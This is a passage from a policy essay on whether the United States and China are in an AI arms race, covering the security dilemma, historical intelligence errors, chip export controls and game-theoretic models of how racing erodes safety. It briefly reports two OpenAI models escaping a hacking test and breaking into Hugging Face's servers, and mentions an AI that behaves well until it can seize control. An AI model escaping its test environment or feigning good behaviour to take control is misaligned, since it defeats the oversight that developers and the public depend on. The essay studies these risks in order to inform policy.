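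One variable is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis offered two tests. A government can ask whether it must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. It can also ask whether, with the forces both sides have now, it would do better to strike first or to wait. The other variable is whether people can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants to be safe can choose the defensive kind, and its rival will see that it has.

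| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell them apart** | A state that only wants safety has to arm like an aggressor | States still alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe |
| **States can tell them apart** | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but aggression still pays | States have little reason to race |

People disagree about whether AI favours attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the reasons for thinking that it does. AI might help someone design a biological weapon, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence, which would let a state attack without fearing retaliation. But James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures would defeat such systems even if a superintelligence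 ran them. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. It is just as unclear whether AI favours the attacker in cyberspace. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, but a software company can use the same AI to find flaws before it releases a product.

AI does badly on the second variable. Governments can count planes and missiles, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI in the same way, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A data centre training a model to design drugs looks much like one training a model to break into computers, and the same model may be able to do both.

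An incident in July 2026 shows how a precaution can look like a threat. *Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The test measured how well the models could attack computers, which a responsible developer would want to know. But a foreign intelligence service would also have noticed that an American company had AIs that could break into real servers without help.

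AI therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, but which column it belongs in depends on facts that nobody has yet. Without them, governments will rely on estimates of what their rivals are doing, and such estimates were badly wrong in three twentieth-century weapons programmes.

### The German bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet germ programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build a uranium bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and many of the physicists who later worked on the American bomb were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were. They believed Germany could be ahead. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the research shrank to a small reactor project that never achieved a self-sustaining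 chain reaction.

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission learned from papers in Strasbourg that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. The United States had started the Manhattan Project because it believed Germany was building one, and by then the project, which cost about $2 billion in all, employed more than 100,000 people. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he heard that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered. The race was one-sided because the Germans were not reacting to the American project. In Richardson's model, the coefficient for Germany's reaction was zero. A real arms race followed with the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project and tested its own bomb in 1949.

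The "missile gap" began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 such missiles in the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, satellite photographs led American intelligence to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States already had dozens, and later evidence suggests that about four of the Soviet launchers were ready.

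The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. Lobbying by the air force, which belongs in Richardson's *g*, explains part of this. But the false estimate also helped to cause the arms race. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, said in 1967 that better knowledge of Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. The Soviet Union built up in turn and had more land-based missiles than the United States by about 1970.

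With biological weapons, the roles were reversed. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. The programme made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, and an anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979.

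The Biological Weapons Convention gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has argued that the United States had encouraged this suspicion by feeding the Soviets false reports of secret weapons work.

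Public statements were a poor guide, since Khrushchev claimed missiles he did not have and Soviet diplomats denied a programme that existed. AI may already have had a small version of the German bomb scare. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

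### What Washington says

American leaders say openly that they are racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It also cites a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". In September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Democrats also want to beat China, though with more regulation.

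These leaders disagree about what the United States would win. Transformer traces how senior Biden officials came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance, which implies a race to a finishing line. Several of Trump's advisers had a different race in mind. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks described a race to dominate the ecosystem, saying that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

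Evidence of an arms race is stronger in the armed forces. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence companies warned Congress about Chinese spending. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles, and gave the size of China's forces as the reason. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of using new technology to seek absolute military superiority and predicted intelligent warfare before long. Each side names the other as a reason for its build-up. But drones and targeting software do not need human-level AI, so their development is weak evidence of a race to build it.

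### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers adopted this approach after an early worry that anyone might misuse advanced AI had narrowed into a worry about China. They aimed to speed up American companies and slow down Chinese ones.

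The latest tightening came in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), aims to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains how it works:

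- Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model of 2023, would reach it.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.
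- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, and it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that the government is treating AI as a matter of national security. But the controversy around Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, may have affected the timing. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), saw the rule as a sign that the controversy was influencing policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has also repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they conclude that it has not raced consistently.

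A ban on chip sales also differs from a build-up because it slows a rival without adding to a country's own forces. It can still feed a security dilemma, since the United States says it is protecting itself while China sees an attempt to keep it weak. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have responded by using chips that stay within the American limits, designing models that need less computing and optimising their software. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher controls drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Most of the visible reaction so far has been industrial, which shows that China reacts to American policy but not that it is building weapons in answer to American AI.

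### Distillation and the size of the gap

The two countries also disagree over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

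If the American official is right, China's progress depends partly on American progress, and each new American model helps rivals catch up. That makes it harder for either country to get far ahead. It also suggests that Chinese companies are following closely behind the leaders, which costs less than trying to overtake them.

Mantell and Stewart's estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity is only a rough guide to the gap. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the gap keeps shrinking. It cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 fourth of 189 models after its release in July. American companies have released stronger models since. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, such as the one that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. China is probably months behind in publicly available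 models, but the gap with the best private American systems is unknown.

### What Beijing says

China has used the language of competition for years. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make it a world leader in the field by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though Wong (2025) observes in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* that Xi did not name the United States. Zhou describes governments everywhere competing fiercely for a commanding position.

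China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest of them, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 calls only for exploring "development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a turning point in history. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

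CNAS reaches a more mixed verdict after examining four interpretations of China's approach to AGI. It finds a messy combination of all four, in which AGI is growing in importance but is not yet the guiding aim. Its advice to Washington is less cautious. It recommends an exercise on how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. An official in Beijing who read those recommendations might well decide to give AGI a higher priority.

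*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay published in *Qiushi* in November 2026, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI leaves commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

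The same essay criticizes "individual countries" for treating too much of AI as a security matter and repeatedly imposing export controls. It blames this for the low trust between great powers, which it says blocks cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessments. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It insists that AI must always stay under human control, but it does not call for slower development. It also does not say that China must reach superintelligence first.

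In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. The *Qiushi* website (2026) reissued the passage on survival eleven days later under a new title, so this was not an isolated article.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to social stability first and cyber threats second in a September essay that did not mention extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). A later column by Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Zhong, by contrast, accepts that loss of control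 is a real risk and blames the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

The Party chose to publish all of these texts, and the history of Biopreparat is a reason not to trust them completely. But they do show what Beijing wants its own officials to hear. If the leadership were preparing the country for an all-out race to superintelligence, it would be odd to tell officials that the result might kill everyone.

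### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a race between the two countries for superintelligence is largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage of this argument, which has four steps:

1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
2. China's government is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy.
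3. The claim that it is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American companies, investors and officials, some of whom profit from it.
4. If enough people in Washington act on the claim, Beijing may start to race in response.

China's actions, as well as its statements, give some support to Step 2. An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors reports no concerted government effort to bring the country's computing under central control, which a state would need for a serious attempt at AGI by scaling up models. Chinese developers have also raised less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their best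 models, which would be strange if China saw them as a decisive weapon.

The article gives many examples of step 3. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks there is a real race, but that it is between American companies, hence the title of his article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

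However, a self-interested claim can still be true, and step 2 is weaker for companies than for the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 Chinese developers were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Small budgets may reflect the difficulty of getting chips more than a lack of ambition. Published plans that omit AGI also don't rule out a secret programme, although a very large one would be difficult to hide.

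The most important part of the argument is the claim that talk of an arms race could help create one, as it did with the missile gap. There is already a little evidence of this in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American AI Action Plan, which announces a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A year later the two presidents were discussing joint guardrails, so the effect can be resisted.

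### Which definition fits

There is clear evidence that the United States and China are competing commercially and racing to adopt AI. They are also competing over whose technology and standards the world will use. Washington promotes American chips and models abroad, while China gives its models away and helped to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026.

The United States and China meet the strict definition of an arms race in military AI, at least in an early form, because each is building up its capabilities and gives the other as a reason. US chip controls and China's efforts to work around them follow the same pattern of action and reaction, but they are closer to economic warfare than to an arms build-up.

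The evidence for a race between the two states to human-level AI is much weaker. American companies are racing to build it, and part of the American government wants to get there before China. China's companies are following quickly, but its government has not visibly made this its aim. The nearest historical parallel is the Allied race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had mostly stopped trying. The comparison is imperfect, because China is only months behind and could speed up. If China's government did decide to race, the first signs would probably be a state takeover of the country's largest data centres and an end to the publication of its best models.

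## How competition changes the amount of safety work

According to one argument, an AI race is dangerous even if every competitor has good intentions and sound judgement. If precautions slow development and finishing first brings an advantage, each competitor will take fewer precautions than it would without rivals. They might all prefer a slower race, but a competitor that slows down alone mainly helps another to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this pressure on companies and countries, particularly on a country that thinks others are not taking comparable measures. It is harder to determine how much a race reduces safety, and under what conditions.

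### A model of the race

In the standard model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
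- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers build nothing.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions gains a team only one point, which rarely changes the winner if µ is 10 but nearly always decides the race if µ is 0.1.

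In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would win anyway, so all the risk comes from competition. In reality, nobody knows how to make human-level AI completely safe, so the model is best read as an account of the risk that competition adds.

### What the teams know

The teams' choices depend on what they know about capabilities. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team's expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). Every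 team chooses this level in equilibrium, unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap ∆ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below *s* − ∆. It would then win with an AI that works with probability *s* − ∆. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team's payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking when *s* − ∆ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently when *es* is greater than ∆. To remove that incentive, the leader has to lower its safety to *s* = ∆/*e*.

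The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 60 percent. If the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. This result is one source of the policy argument for keeping a large lead.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of a disaster. In the table, *a* stands for *e*(*n* − 1) + 1.

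| What teams know | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Chance of disaster when µ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*a*), if µ < *a* | *a*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

With two teams, the formulas give these results:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
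|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that does not know whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only make a victory it would have had anyway less safe. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as a rule that more knowledge means more danger, but their formulas allow exceptions. In the second row, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has no need to hurry. In the third row, where capability matters more, making capabilities public raises the risk, because the two teams then need only be close in capability to produce a dangerous winner. When each team knows only its own capability,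 both must be weak, which is rare.

The safest case, complete ignorance, is also the least realistic one today. Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to it in 2013, when they knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can compare their models with everything their rivals release, but they know much less about unreleased models. The United States and China are therefore somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases.

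### How many competitors

In the 2013 race model, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67 to 83 percent when all capabilities are public. But adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

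Two recent models of companies also find that having more competitors does harm. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that additional firms shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. When there are few firms, however, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they have some to spare for precautions. UChicago Harris (2026) therefore concludes that restricting computing power does not always help.

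In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a similar race. When two companies compete, they devote 11 percent of their computing to making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies, these figures rise to 50 and 75 percent, and with four, to 95 and 81 percent. Gan chose the inputs to produce the three-company figures, so the direction of change is more informative than the exact numbers.

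*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that risk is highest with only two players. In its model, every player gets a working technology and uses it to compete for a prize. Each decides how tightly to restrict its own version, and the loosest restrictions set the risk for everyone. The conclusion holds provided that players value winning no more than avoiding a disaster. With more rivals, a player who loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, but would still die in any disaster it caused. In one example, players value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a disaster, but a small advantage in strength nearly decides the contest. Even the most cautious equilibrium then has a 42 percent chance of disaster with two players and a 32 percent chance with five.

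Polborn and Gan disagree partly about what causes the disaster. Polborn assumes a single unknown danger level that is the same for everyone, so five equally bold players are no more likely to cross it than one. Gan gives each company its own chance of causing a disaster. A third competitor beside the United States and China adds little risk if every advanced AI shares the same flaw, but it adds another chance of disaster if each developer can make its own fatal mistake.

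### Rival states, luck and secrecy

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the 2013 model to two states developing a dangerous military technology. Its main addition is luck, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. A state whose score is ahead by *L* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the results match those of the 2013 model.

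Decisive races, in which a small lead nearly settles the outcome, are usually more dangerous because giving up safety raises the chance of winning more. When luck matters a lot, public information about capabilities is safer than private information, because states that discover they are far apart compete less and states that discover they are close gain little by reducing safety. When enmity is high and the race is very decisive, public information is more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, this switch happens when decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6. Even then, states that know no one's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

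Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and secrecy near the end. In 2023 they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Their case for openness is weaker now that it seems closer, unless a lead of a few months still gives little advantage.

They illustrate the theory with four historical cases:

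- The missile gap is their example of a state that raced because it believed it was far behind and could not check.
- In the space race, the launch of Sputnik showed that the two sides were close. Washington revived a delayed satellite project and launched four months later.
- South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, and no rival started a race in response.
- Most states that can see they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

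These cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of information and gap. They also mostly show how fast states built weapons, not how many precautions they dropped.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster, as a failed weapons experiment might. Both states then spend less on safety, because each controls only part of the risk and gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits AI better than the original, since the second state to build a human-level AI could also lose control of it.

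In the model, enmity can come from an existing rivalry between states or from a technology so important that losing would seriously threaten either of them. Even bitter rivals would not risk much for a slightly better fighter jet. Convincing a government that AI will decide who dominates the world therefore has the same effect in the model as making it hate its rival more.

They also suggest that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do, since democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, a democracy responds to such a rival by lowering its own safety. But the comparison with war casualties is weak if the disaster would also kill or depose the autocrat.

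### Whether competitors spend cheaper safety on speed

In the 2013 model, giving every team a way to make AI safe with a much smaller loss of score could only help. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the effect is the same as doubling µ, which turns the first row of the worked examples into the third. Teams give up no more score than before and get up to twice as much safety.

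In other models, competitors can trade some of a safety improvement for speed or power. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as a driver might go faster after putting on a seat belt. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. The risk does fall when a developer is already working at the limit of what is technically practical, because it cannot turn extra safety into more performance. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful to developers who care little about safety, while cautious ones may respond to a small improvement by taking more risks.

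Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that safety research can increase the total risk when states are holding back their most dangerous technology. As an invented example, suppose a state refuses to deploy a powerful AI with a 30 percent chance of disaster and uses a weaker one with a 2 percent chance. If research cuts the first risk to 15 percent, the state may decide to deploy the powerful AI, raising its risk from 2 to 15 percent. Further research would then reduce the risk, because the state has no riskier system to switch to. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase possible in its own model but highly unlikely in practice, since it depends on restrictive assumptions.

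Gan's estimates are less alarming. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the companies speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across several such improvements, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, even though the companies race harder. These results depend on assumed inputs, and *Notes on risk compensation* leaves open whether the effect would be large or small for AI. But they are a reason to expect that better safety methods would still reduce the risk, though by less than if companies kept their old pace.

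### If safety makes AI more useful

The argument that competition reduces safety work assumes that precautions slow development. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states that rivals push alignment towards the lowest workable level if alignment work slows the growth of capability. If a precaution instead raises a team's score, every team in the 2013 model will adopt it, even at maximum enmity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems also affect what developers do.

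Some safety work makes AI more useful. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that doesn't, and an army has little use for a drone that attacks the wrong target. Other precautions, such as months of extra testing or keeping a finished model away from important computers, mostly slow a project down. Rivalry should reduce these precautions much more than the work that makes AI useful. Yet they matter most against the danger Cotra describes, an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take control. Such an AI would seem reliable to customers and generals, so they would see no reason to ask for more caution.

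### If there is no finishing line

In the 2013 model, teams choose once and the race ends when someone wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and both firms risk disaster whenever the better of their AIs is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, but neither ever wins outright.

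Racing is then no longer inevitable. The firms race when the risk is low, and the leader holds back when it is high. In between, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, as in the second of the two farm games, because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. Restraint works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest, which applies to teams that choose once and cannot react to each other.

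*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even delay deployment, because firms may wait to learn from a rival's. As of late 2026, AI development looks more like a long contest than a short race, because companies keep releasing better models and nobody has won. That could change if a state came to believe that the next model would decide the contest.

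### If the rivals differ

Teams in the 2013 model differ only in capability. If they also differ in how much they want to win, their average attitude predicts the risk poorly. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines the level of risk, and the others match it. A careful player that kept tighter restrictions would lose strength without making anyone safer, because the reckless player would still expose everyone to the danger. Caution in Washington or Beijing alone would therefore not make the race safe.

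A state's position in the race also affects its choices. In the 2013 model with public information, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues find that this holds when enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, because that state has little to gain from cutting corners and waits until it catches up. When enmity is high and the state behind is capable enough to win by cutting corners, that state becomes the main danger, and the risk falls if it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for this. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, though players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Governments may act differently from volunteers in an experiment, since they have more advisers and more to lose. Still, China seems to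 be a few months behind in publicly released AI models, which is about the position of a frustrated but capable competitor.

### If a state is not one chooser

All the models of states treat each country as a single player with a single aim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among the limitations of its two-player model, because private companies and smaller states may also be racing. The 2013 formulas show roughly how much the number of competitors matters. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Six companies with an enmity of 0.3 are therefore as dangerous as two states with an enmity of 0.9, and at µ = 1 both races have a 44 percent chance of disaster. Merging each country's companies into a national project would make the race safer only if it raised enmity by a smaller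 factor than it reduced the number of competitors.

Within a government, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders can also judge the same uncertainty differently, according to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. A defence ministry may see a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster, while a trade ministry sees it as a commercial setback, so the country's enmity depends on which ministry decides. The models also assume that whoever chooses the safety level knows what it is. In a real project, the engineers may know that a test went badly while the minister who sets the deadline does not. The state then takes a larger risk than anyone in charge intended.

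## Whether a disaster that would hit everyone deters a race

If a misaligned AI would ruin the winner of a race as well as the loser, a rational government seems to have little reason to rush to build one. A common answer is that a government cannot protect its country by standing aside while its rival takes the risk. That is right if the rival will go ahead no matter what, but if the rival might hold back too, standing aside can protect the country.

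### An example with numbers

In this invented example, State A and State B can each deploy a powerful AI now or wait until it is safe. If one or both deploy now, there is a 0.3 probability of ruin, in which case each state loses *D*. Without ruin, a state that deployed alone gets a prize of 10 and the other gets 0. If both deployed, each expects half the prize. If both wait, each gets 5 with no risk of ruin. The table gives expected payoffs, with State A's first.

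| | State B waits | State B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | 5, 5 | −0.3*D*, 7 − 0.3*D* |
| **State A deploys** | 7 − 0.3*D*, −0.3*D* | 3.5 − 0.3*D*, 3.5 − 0.3*D* |

If State A is sure that State B will deploy, deploying is better for State A by 3.5 however large *D* is, because State A faces the same chance of ruin whether or not it deploys. If State A is sure that State B will wait, waiting is worth 5 with no risk of ruin and deploying is worth 7 − 0.3*D*, so waiting is better when *D* is above about 6.7.

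Below 6.7 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first farm game. Both states deploy, though each would prefer that both waited. Above 6.7 it is an assurance game (or stag hunt), like the second farm game. It has two equilibria, one where both states wait and one where both deploy, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

When the disaster would be worse, a state also needs less confidence that its rival will wait in order to wait itself. If State A thinks State B will wait with probability *q*, it should wait when *q* is above 3.5/(0.3*D* + 1.5). This threshold is 78 percent when *D* is 10, 47 percent when *D* is 20, and 21 percent when *D* is 50. *D* has no effect on State A's decision only if State A is certain that State B will deploy.

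### When both sides can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one will build AGI. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Being first is worth *G* more than being second. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for misalignment, misuse and conflict between great powers.

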